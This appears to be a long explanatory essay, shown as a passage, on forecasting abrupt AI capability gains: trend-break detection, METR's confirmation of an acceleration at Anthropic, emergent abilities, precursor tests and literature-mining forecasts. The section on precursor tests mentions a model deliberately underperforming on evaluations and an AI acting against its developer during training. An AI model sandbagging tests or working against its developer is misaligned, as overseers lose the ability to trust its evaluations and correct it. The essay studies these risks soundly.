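The first test used simulated data, so the correct answer was known. In the simulation, the capability of AI models rose along a straight line until a chosen date, then along a steeper one. The difficulty of new benchmarks rose steadily throughout. The simulation generated benchmark scores from these values and added random noise. The detector received only the scores, as a real observer would, and had to estimate the capabilities from them.

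It then fitted two lines to the best models, chose the breakpoint itself and calculated:

slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint ÷ slope before it

If the ratio passed a set limit, the detector reported an acceleration. Ho and colleagues later applied the method to real data with a limit of 2.

The delay of two to three months assumes moderate noise and an acceleration that affects every model. Larger accelerations, of four or eight times, made little difference to the delay. Noise mattered much more, and raising it from half to four times the normal level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

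Suppose one period in ten contained an acceleration and the detector caught every one. With its average false-alarm rate of 38%, the detector would give 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones in a hundred periods. An alarm would therefore raise the chance of an acceleration from 10% to only about 23%.

The detector probably raises so many false alarms partly because it can put the breakpoint wherever it fits best. When few models come after the breakpoint, one or two lucky scores can make the second line steep. Anthropic's estimates for Mythos Preview had the same weakness, since moving the breakpoint by one model more than doubled the result.

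The detector also missed the 2024 acceleration, which should have been the easiest to find, because the ratio of 1.95 was just below the limit of 2. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic would also fall short. A lower limit would catch both cases but would presumably produce even more false alarms. Ho and colleagues call their method fairly ad hoc and suggest that established techniques for monitoring data as they arrive might do better.

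### Why the real case took thirteen months

If Anthropic's acceleration began in October 2025, METR publicly confirmed it about thirteen months later. That delay is several times longer than in the simulation, although the change was almost the same size.

Some of the delay was statistical. The simulated detector could use the best models from a whole industry that had sped up at once, but Anthropic's acceleration showed up only in its own leading models, and it releases only a few of those a year. After six months, the main evidence was Mythos Preview, which might have been a one-off. The models that could settle the question finished training between July and October.

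Access caused more of the delay. METR began its work about ten months after the acceleration started, worked for eleven weeks and published a week later. McCandlish says Anthropic started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic therefore suspected an acceleration well before the public had independent evidence of one.

Outside confirmation took thirteen months, but hints appeared sooner. Anthropic's cautious estimate for Mythos Preview was already close to the final answer. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the company's technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. A forecaster who trusted a developer's own figures could have reached a conclusion a month or two earlier, or half a year earlier with more tolerance for error.

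The delay also makes other signals look earlier than they were. A warning of faster progress in August 2026 would have come almost three months before METR's report, but ten months after the acceleration began.

### Perhaps each acceleration will fade

Some observers expect these periods of fast progress to end without permanently speeding up the trend. In their view, AI advances through a series of S-curves. A new method gives small gains at first, then large ones while developers learn to use it, then small ones again as they exhaust the easy improvements. Progress seems to accelerate in the steep middle of each curve, but over a longer period several curves could add up to a fairly steady trend.

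*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's early 2026 update, predicts that growth in time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and the post attributes the difference to reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning used only a small part of the compute budget, developers could increase it very quickly by taking compute from elsewhere. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

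The predicted slowdown had not clearly begun by November 2026. The longest time horizon had grown roughly eightfold since the start of the year, though measurements of such long tasks are very uncertain. The prediction also allows for a slowdown in 2027, so it hasn't failed yet.

METR's account of Anthropic suggests a different future. If AI now causes most of the acceleration by speeding up research, better models should speed up research further until something else becomes scarce. But the two explanations could each be right about a different period. New training methods might have started the acceleration in late 2025, with AI's help becoming more important as those methods matured. From test scores alone, the start of a self-reinforcing process looks much like the steep part of an S-curve. Forecasters could tell them apart only once growth flattened or steepened again.

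### A trend break as a safety limit

A break in the trend can also serve as a safety threshold. Anthropic has set one at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development. Unlike a list of dangerous skills, this kind of threshold could catch a sudden change that nobody had thought to test for.

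The difficulty is that the limit is a single number and the measurement is a range. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the data allow Anthropic to have been either side of its line. In August the company reported a speed-up of less than 2. When METR ran Anthropic's private numbers, 80,000 Hours reports, they came to 1.97. A small change in the choice of benchmarks or in the starting date could move that result across the limit. (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.)

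A lower threshold would give more time to prepare, but would also trigger expensive precautions more often when nothing had changed. Waiting for a clearer measurement would leave less time to prepare. If progress were twice as fast as before, a thirteen-month delay would allow more than two years' worth of progress at the old rate before the safeguards were in place. Anthropic has since stated in its IPO filing that it has crossed its threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

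## Can tests on today's models foretell a sudden new ability?

The long wait to confirm Anthropic's acceleration would matter less if existing models showed signs of the abilities later models will have. Researchers have looked for such signs in several ways, mostly in models far weaker than today's best. They have had some success with particular tasks when predicting only a short way ahead.

### Why a score can leap while a model improves smoothly

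Developers train a language model by having it predict the next piece of text, over and over, across a huge collection of writing. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Loss follows a fairly dependable formula, called a scaling law:

loss = e + a ÷ N^α + b ÷ T^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and T is the amount of training text. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to existing models. As a developer increases N and T, the last two terms shrink and the loss falls smoothly towards e.

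A model's score on a multi-step task can behave very differently from its accuracy on each step. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the model is equally accurate on each. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
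| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising accuracy per step from 80% to 85% adds less than 3 points to the final score, but raising it from 90% to 95% adds about 24. A forecaster who looked only at final answers would see almost no progress and then a sudden new ability, while one who tracked the individual steps would see steady improvement and could estimate when the final score would rise sharply.

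The size of the jump also depends on how far apart successive models are. If a task requires 20 correct steps, and a company's current model gets 80% of steps right while its next one gets 95%, the public score rises from about 1% to 36% on release day. A model of intermediate size would have scored somewhere in between, but the company may never have trained one.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

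*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind review by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, describes the evidence. Most of the apparent leaps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, came from multiple-choice questions or tasks that required an exact match. When Schaeffer and colleagues used scores that gave credit for nearly correct answers, the curves became smoother and easier to predict.

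Sparse data can create the same illusion. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) points out that earlier studies often had only about five models spread over an enormous range of computing power. With many more models, it found smooth S-curves on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

But some leaps remain when researchers change the scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually, and still found that improvement began abruptly on two standard tests. A leap can also reflect a real threshold inside the model. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) reports that a model can't solve a certain kind of retrieval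 problem without a minimum number of layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Chance also plays a part, since the same model trained from different random starting points can end up in one of two separate groups, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). The average over many runs may rise gradually, but a developer who trains one very large model gets only one of the outcomes.

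Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation, that apparent leaps come from the choice of measure, is right in many cases but not all. It is also less useful for forecasting than it appears. Shah and colleagues note that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the leap, and that people usually care about the abrupt one. For example, people need a program to run, and one that is nearly right may not.

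### Finetuning a small model to see what is near

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would appear using only models that still scored no better than chance. They finetuned the models, which means training them further on examples of one task. Finetuned models start to beat chance at a higher loss, so a weaker model can show the ability early. The ability appears earlier when the model is finetuned on more examples.

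They describe a model's score on the task as:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. A sets how quickly the score then rises. To find out how finetuning moves E, they finetune on different numbers of examples, n, and fit a second formula:

E = k × (log n)^p + c

Setting n to the small number of examples that a user might put in an ordinary prompt then gives the predicted loss at which a model will have the ability without finetuning.

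In the main test, Snell and colleagues fitted these formulas to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during its training, and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats (a unit of loss) of the true loss. They then left out the strongest of the small models to see how early the method would have worked. The method could predict success on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 times for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

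The growth rate of training compute gives a rough lead time for each of these distances. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, compute would take about 19 months to grow 4.3 times and about 8 months to grow 1.9 times. But compute doesn't always grow so evenly. Shah and colleagues estimate that it grew roughly tenfold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is further ahead than the method can forecast on any of the four tasks.

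An error of 0.1 nats can also be large in practice. In a further experiment on APPS, a hard programming test, Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear after the loss fell by another 0.15 nats, which would take a model of about 325 billion parameters. They gave a range of 250 to 500 billion but had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test the prediction.

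The success rate is also hard to interpret because larger models were already known to succeed on the four main tasks. The experiment therefore couldn't produce the most important kind of false alarm, a predicted ability that never arrives. It didn't cover long tasks that combine many skills, where Snell and colleagues think finetuning may work less well. Finetuning seems best for checking whether a specific, well-defined skill is close.

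### Predicting one ability from others

Ruan and colleagues collected standard test scores for 77 public models from 21 families, without training any models themselves. They found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, a sort of general ability, captured nearly 80% by itself. They then fitted an S-curve relating these three numbers to performance on a harder task.

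To test the method, the researchers fitted it to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, they could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where scores would rise sharply. Predictions from training compute had much larger errors. The researchers also used models that scored over ten points lower than GPT-4 to predict how well it would carry out tasks over many steps as an agent.

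Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 new models. The predictions held up well, even for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. This is better evidence than a test on old data, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the answers. However, the method needs a model's scores on the standard tests before it can predict anything else. It can show that a new model probably has an ability nobody has tested, but it can't predict when such a model will arrive.

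Pimpale and colleagues added dates. Their preferred method uses a straight line to predict a model's rating from its release date, then an S-curve to predict its benchmark score from the rating. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods on 38 existing models by fitting each one to older models and predicting newer ones. Typical errors ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points, with 9.5 for the method they preferred. (A method based on benchmark scores did slightly better, but those scores were not available for enough of the leading models.)

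They then made forecasts for three tests of AI agents, which cover fixing software, cybersecurity and AI research engineering:

| Test | January 2026, simple set-up | January 2026, best set-up | Date of strong performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
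| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1, the expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two tests assume the best set-up, and the brackets give 95% intervals. The interval for RE-Bench is nearly eight years wide, which is too wide to help much in planning for a sudden change. The narrower intervals may understate the uncertainty, because some of the test periods lasted only two months, too short to show much about errors a year ahead.

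The method also can't predict an acceleration, because it assumes that ratings rise along a straight line. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost everything to data from before reasoning models became dominant, and warned that progress might be faster than they forecast. The S-curve can still turn steady general progress into a leap on one benchmark, so the method is more useful for forecasting jumps in a single ability than changes of pace.

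### Many abilities have no usable trend

All these methods work only if the ability follows a regular curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested how often this happens in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, using 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. As the loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores were too noisy to predict, showed no trend, changed direction, got worse as models improved, or suddenly jumped.

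Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average score on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using 20 times less compute than the model itself used. Ups and downs on separate tasks partly cancel out in an average, so a forecaster can predict general ability fairly accurately and still be wrong about the one ability that matters.

The pattern can also change with details that seem unimportant. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found different patterns on three of them. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. On another task, one study found no trend because its models were too similar. Researchers may therefore miss a trend because of how they set up the experiment, or lose a clear one when they change the test.

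More careful experiments may help. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that small models look erratic mainly because researchers don't tune their training settings enough. They used models of 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of one with 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. A law was visible with 64 combinations but became accurate only with 256. Small models need this search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

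This result concerns loss, however, and forecasting loss well does not solve the 39% problem. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, but they accept that those abilities may be hard to predict. Small errors also grow as the forecast extends to larger models.

### Precursor tests and how they fail

Safety researchers often take a simpler approach. For a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help, they test for a precursor, an ability they expect to appear earlier. As long as new models fail the test, the developer assumes that somewhat larger models will also be safe. Early safety policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied on a gap, which some call a safety buffer, between the precursor and the dangerous ability.

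Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that developers have little reason to count on a gap between a precursor ability and the one it is meant to predict. The gap may be smaller than they expect, and a model may then gain both abilities between two rounds of testing. For example, a 10-step problem might serve as the precursor to the 20-step problem. A model that gets 80% of steps right solves 11% of the short problems and 1% of the long ones. If the next model gets 95% of steps right, it solves 60% of the short problems and 36% of the long ones, and the developer discovers both abilities at the same time.

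A precursor may also fail to appear before the dangerous ability. Something such as a new training method could produce both abilities together, or a model could develop the dangerous one without the expected precursor.

Better elicitation, or getting a model to use more of the abilities it has, could also raise both at once. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A forecast based on the model's size or training would have missed this increase because neither had changed. The problem persists in newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3.

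A model that passes a precursor test has the ability being tested, but a model that fails may have it too. The testers may not have found the right method, or the model may have deliberately done badly, which Barnett and Thiergart consider possible. Finetuning the model on the task before testing can reduce both problems, but only where people can supply good examples.

How much it matters when a precursor test fails depends on the danger. If the worry is misuse by criminals, a developer can still test the finished model thoroughly and decide not to release it. That warning comes late but may be early enough. If the worry is that the AI itself acts against its developer, harm could begin during training or internal use, before the final tests. Barnett and Thiergart show that precursor tests can fail in these ways, but they don't count how often this happens, so nobody can give the tests a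 likelihood ratio.

### Do whole models make large jumps?

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more optimistic about gradual progress. In their safety plans, they assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability should not jump far ahead of the compute, data and research effort that go into it. They still allow for very fast progress over time, since AI could greatly increase the research effort.

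Shah and colleagues' main evidence is that broad measures tend to improve smoothly. In Ruan and colleagues' data, for example, general ability rises steadily as compute increases about 100,000-fold. Another study is less reassuring, because its predictions of overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by up to 20 percentage points. Shah and colleagues also rely on AI Impacts' historical cases, so their conclusion that jumps are rare is not fully independent of that earlier work.

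They accept that scores on individual tasks can jump, but find that most reported jumps are no larger than 50 points. They find only a few cases where scores rose from chance to above 90%. GPT-3's scores did so on mathematics word problems, and GPT-4's did on a test meant to trip up language models. In both cases, training compute had grown roughly tenfold or more, so models trained with intermediate amounts of compute might have shown a gradual rise.

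Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most convincing argument for future jumps. Once a model can reason coherently for long enough, it might gain many abilities at once. In a modest existing example, asking a model to write out its reasoning helps only if the model is large enough. But that threshold is just the size at which written reasoning starts to beat direct answers, and scores with written reasoning improve smoothly on average. Shah and colleagues expect other thresholds to matter little, because thresholds are common in technology and large jumps are rare. That reply is not very strong, since the first transatlantic flight and the intercontinental missile were both large jumps that came from crossing a threshold.

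Later models mostly support the review's claim about general ability. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.2 were only a few months ahead of the trend, and neither went from broadly incapable to reliable in one step. METR attributes most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research. That help counts as extra research effort, so the acceleration is also consistent with the claim.

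But this also makes the claim hard to disprove. A defender could explain almost any surprise by saying that research effort had increased, and outsiders can't check because developers rarely publish how much effort or compute went into a model. Knowing that ability keeps pace with these inputs is therefore of limited help to a forecaster who needs a date.

### Abilities that today's models don't have

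In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) objects to forecasting from current abilities. He accepts that past trends are often the best guide to tasks AI can already do passably. For tasks it can't do at all, he thinks past trends lead people to expect a slightly better version of the present.

His best evidence is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics, all of which were central to AI by 2025. Economists made similar mistakes. In 2013 Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every situation a computer might face. Within a decade, models were learning many tasks without such rules.

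Erdil prefers to estimate how hard a task is, starting from the human brain. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 by the age of 30. Developers had already used more than that to train a single model, so he concludes that AI mainly lacks algorithms as good as the brain's. Evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find the brain's algorithms. AI developers had used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 in total, and Erdil expects this to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That would cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten. If the right algorithm is equally likely to be found at each of these powers of ten, the chance of finding it by 2030 is up to 20%. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more compute.

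The equal spread is a guess, and another reasonable guess could give a very different figure. Nothing in the calculation would change as a breakthrough approached, either, so it works more like a base rate.

His reasoning about which abilities will come first is more useful. Evolution had much longer to improve human movement and perception than scientific reasoning, so AI should match people at science before it matches them at movement and perception, even if science looks harder. AI's recent solutions to open mathematical problems fit this prediction. A forecaster could use this reasoning to choose which missing abilities to test for, then finetune today's models to check whether any are close.

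## Can research milestones and publication patterns warn of a breakthrough?

Tests on today's models can show whether a particular ability is close, but someone first has to choose which ability to test. Experts may know which missing abilities would lead to many others. Research papers may also show where a field is heading before any model has new abilities.

### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find early warning signs in AI progress. Experts choose an event to watch for, list the milestones on the way to it, and draw an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would help with the second. The "canaries", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air, are the milestones with many outgoing arrows or those on the only route to something important. Once AI reaches a canary, several other advances should become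 more likely, perhaps in quick succession.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on "high-level machine intelligence", AI that matches an average adult on the mental skills needed for economically useful work. They used interviews from 2019 and early 2020 with 25 experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. The experts described 40 limitations of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and each limitation can become a milestone. However, Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map without the experts and call it "far from definitive". It produced three canaries:

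- Separate, abstract representations of the things in an input. These should help with grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts and flexible memory.
- Flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, recognise it and use it again. This should help AI to keep learning and to revise old conclusions.
- Concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. These should help AI to reason about causes.

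Some of the predicted advances have arrived, as models now write grammatical text and have begun to solve open problems in mathematics. According to the map, abstract representations should have come first, but nobody can date that milestone because it describes something inside the model and Cremer and Whittlestone didn't specify a test for it. Models may have passed it unnoticed, or they may have learned grammar and mathematics in some other way. Either way, a forecaster watching for this canary would have had no warning.

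The other two canaries are just as hard to score. Models can keep notes and search them, which is part of flexible memory, but developers still seem to add most lasting knowledge by training a new version. Models can also answer questions about what people intend, though researchers disagree about how far they understand intention. Without dates for the canaries, forecasters cannot calculate lead times or count false alarms.

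Cremer and Whittlestone expected some of these problems. They warn that maps are less reliable when the target is broad, and that further advances may follow a canary too quickly for anyone to prepare. They accept some false alarms because they would rather watch too many milestones than miss an important one. They also worry that a good map could speed up AI by showing developers what to work on. The method would be easier to check if experts specified a test for each canary and recorded how soon they expected the next advances.

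### Telling a fast path from a slow one

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (early 2025), the technology writer Steve Newman describes the slowest and fastest futures he finds plausible, then looks for observable differences between them. This is a sensible way to find signals, but Newman gives no probabilities, so we can't calculate exact likelihood ratios from his indicators.

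In his slow future, AI improves mainly at neat tasks with clear right answers, and has not changed the world drastically by 2035. In the fast one, AI increasingly does the research that improves AI. Even then, he doubts that AGI, which he defines as AI that can replace people in over 95% of economic activity at a reasonable cost, would arrive before the end of 2028. If the fast future were coming, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Six can be scored at least roughly:

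| Indicator | Evidence by November 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained progress in reasoning | The longest time horizon rose from about five hours to about a working week in 2026 | Met on tasks with checkable answers |
| Success at messy workplace tasks | None of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee | Not clearly met |
| People using AI for longer tasks | Claude could write code for hours by late 2025, but Naam finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than on tests | Partly met |
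| A larger model that is better at many things, preferably by the end of 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026 | Met about four months late |
| Rapid growth in spending on data centres | The computing capacity added for AI doubles every nine months | Probably met |
| A breakthrough every year as important as reasoning models | No single public technique stands out | Unclear |

Overall, the results are closer to Newman's fast future than to his slow one, but the evidence is weakest for messy work, where the two futures differ most. His list also includes resistance to trickery and adoption beyond enthusiasts. He set no figure for either, so two people could score them differently from the same evidence.

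The indicators also failed to give a clear early warning of the acceleration at Anthropic. Newman thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but doubted that outsiders could see it. The thirteen-month wait for METR's report supported his doubt. A forecaster who waited for a new public breakthrough would probably have missed the acceleration altogether.

Even METR's figure does not show which future is coming. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, while in Newman's slow future AI makes researchers work about twice as fast. Faster researchers may still have to wait for experiments, so doubling their speed may not double the pace of model improvement.

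### Forecasting which topics will grow

Newman and the canary experts could only watch for things they had thought of, whereas a computer can search the whole research literature. In September 2011, IARPA (2011), the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). It ran until 2017 and analysed scientific papers and patents in English and Chinese to try to identify emerging technologies two to five years ahead. As an example of a possible sign, IARPA's Jason Matheny says in AFCEA's *Decoding the Future for National Security* that scientists often cite a small group of publications before a major breakthrough.

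FUSE did not produce a single accuracy figure, partly because its researchers struggled to define success. Its founding manager, Dewey Murdick, later described the difficulties in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (2020), written with Klavans, Boyack and colleagues. A few extra papers could make a tiny topic appear to be growing explosively. Information from later years also leaked into the forecasting systems' training data.

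The FUSE team eventually borrowed a measure from weather forecasting:

critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

If a forecaster predicts 50 of 100 storms but also gives 100 false alarms, the score is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. FUSE set its threshold at 25% because that is about as well as forecasters can predict major storms three days ahead.

Klavans and colleagues applied this threshold to science as a whole. They used citations to sort about 40 million papers into roughly 100,000 research communities, each working on a particular problem. They counted a community's growth as exceptional if its share of all published papers rose by at least 8% a year over three years. They predicted such growth from four signs: how recently the community's share had peaked, how new its papers were, whether it had begun citing newer work, and how many of its papers appeared in leading journals.

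The forecasts never reached 25% when small communities were included, but they did in most years for communities with at least 20 papers, and in ten of the eleven computing disciplines. In one dataset, 27,302 communities had at least 20 papers in 2013, and 4.3% of them went on to grow exceptionally. Among those whose share of papers was at its highest that year, 17.9% did. This sign therefore has a likelihood ratio of nearly 5, which makes it quite useful for predicting a topic's growth.

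But a topic often grows because a discovery has already happened. Klavans and colleagues give the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In 2004, researchers found a scalable way to make it, and many people working on related materials then switched to graphene. Counting their papers would have identified the growing field only after that discovery.

*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* used the same approach on 55,975 clusters of papers and forecast exceptional growth for 3 to 4% of them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses similar clusters to decide what experts should examine. In *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) selected clusters that were related to US defence research, had many recent papers and influenced other fields. They then asked AI researchers what the work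 might lead to. They state that "data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions", and CSET does not present this method as a way to foresee sudden advances.

### Forecasting which ideas will meet

A new idea often combines two old ones, so a computer might be able to predict which ideas researchers will combine next. Science4Cast, a 2021 contest, tested this on AI research. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of about 143,000 papers. They built a network by linking any two concepts that appeared in the same title or abstract. *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers* (2022) describes the contest, in which programs received the network up to 2017 and predicted which new links would form by 2020.

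The best programs ranked a pair of concepts that later became linked above one that did not up to 93% of the time. This rose to more than 99% for pairs that appeared together in at least three later papers. However, only 1 to 3% of unlinked pairs became linked, so even programs that rank this well could give many false alarms.

Much of the predictions' success came from the popularity of the concepts. Researchers are likely to combine "neural network", for example, with almost anything sooner or later. A simple formula that added up each concept's existing links beat some of the machine-learning programs. Krenn and colleagues point out that their predictions don't show whether a new combination will matter, and that a predictable link may not be surprising.

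Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, used more than 21 million papers and their citations to estimate the impact of concept pairs that nobody had published on yet. In most of their experiments, their program ranked a high-impact pair above a lower-impact one more than 90% of the time. But citations measure attention from other researchers, and a popular idea does not necessarily make AI models much better.

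### Forecasting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, came closer to predicting capability. They gave a language model descriptions of two research ideas and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. The model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 finetuned on 6,000 earlier comparisons, could also search older papers. On 1,585 new pairs, it chose correctly 77% of the time. Without finetuning, it did little better than chance.

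The researchers also compared it with people on 45 pairs about language models. The system got 64.4% right, while the majority vote of five specialists got 48.9%. The specialists knew their subjects well, and most had published on them, so their poor result shows how hard it is to tell from a promising description whether an idea will work.

Published papers may contain hints about which idea won, so Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 pairs that involved unpublished ideas. It got 21 right (63.6%), a score that random guessing would match or beat about 8% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later found that small finetuned models can match or beat leading models at similar comparisons.

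A developer could use such a system to decide which experiments to run first. It would be less useful for predicting a jump, because it chooses the better of two ideas without estimating how much better that idea is. It also needs a description of both ideas, and developers rarely describe their most valuable ones publicly.

FUSE tried to predict which topics would emerge or grow, as did Klavans and colleagues. Science4Cast predicted new combinations of concepts, and Wen and colleagues predicted which idea would do better in a comparison. None of these methods predicts a break in AI capability.

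### A claim to predict breakthroughs

Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) claim to predict breakthroughs, though in medicine rather than AI. Kris Willis, a former NIH official who worked on the project, describes the method in *Making Our Own Luck*. The team sorted about 18 million papers into 50,000 topics and studied 21 that had led to famous discoveries. They found that each discovery followed a burst of new papers, many by scientists moving in from other topics, and that these papers quickly became influential. Willis reports that this pattern appears, on average, about five years before a transformative discovery.

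The team then looked for the same pattern between 1994 and 1997. They found 18 cases and traced 17 of them to a later breakthrough. The exception was a group of painkillers that included Vioxx, which its manufacturer withdrew because of heart risks. The result is impressive, but the sample is small and Willis does not report how many breakthroughs came without the pattern. The definition of a breakthrough is also loose, since one of the 17 was a set of questionnaires about quality of life with HIV.

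The date of a discovery can also be unclear. In 1994 researchers identified a gene involved in obesity, and the next year they showed that it produces leptin, a hormone that controls appetite. The method detected the pattern in data from 1996, 14 years before the discovery won a major prize but after the main experiments, so in this case it detected an important discovery early but did not predict it.

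Forecasters also have more time in medicine than in AI. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* used publication patterns to identify research topics that would later produce approved drugs. It flagged 80% of the drugs in advance, and 65% at least eight years before approval. A promising drug still has to go through years of trials, while an AI developer can put a new training method into a product within months, perhaps before enough papers exist to form a pattern.

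### When the papers stop

Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers an atomic bomb. He had helped discover one form of fission two years earlier and hoped to find responses to his work. Instead, he found that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that their research had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

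Flyorov was right that the Americans were hiding their work. American physicists had begun withholding fission papers in 1940. But he could not tell from the missing papers how far the work had advanced or when a bomb would be ready. The first test came in July 1945, more than three years after his letter. The Soviet government also had better evidence, because in 1941 its spies had obtained British documents about a possible bomb.

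Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, so the sudden silence that followed was unusual enough to be informative. War might have reduced the number of physics papers in general, but it could not so easily explain why one of the most exciting topics had disappeared. A program that looked for growing topics would have wrongly classified fission as a field in decline.

The same inference from silence is much weaker for AI because leading developers publish little even when nothing special is happening. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. Suppose a developer publishes nothing about its best methods in 95% of the six-month periods that end in a break and in 90% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.06, so silence would raise a 10% chance of a break to 10.5%.

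A change in what a developer publishes could be more informative. If several companies stopped publishing on one topic but kept publishing on others, they might have found something valuable. The same might be true if a productive team suddenly stopped publishing. But researchers also change jobs, and companies sometimes tighten their rules for all publications. A forecaster would need to count how often these pauses occurred without a breakthrough, and the paper-mining studies measured growth rather than pauses.

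Outsiders sometimes learn that important evidence is missing, as when Anthropic cut material from METR's report. The cuts show that Anthropic had something it did not want to share, but they came too late to warn of the acceleration.

### What people could see before the reasoning models

The reasoning models of September 2024 are a good test because both the research and the rumours left a public record. The main signs were:

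- January 2022: Google researchers showed that large models solve more problems when a prompt encourages them to write out intermediate steps.
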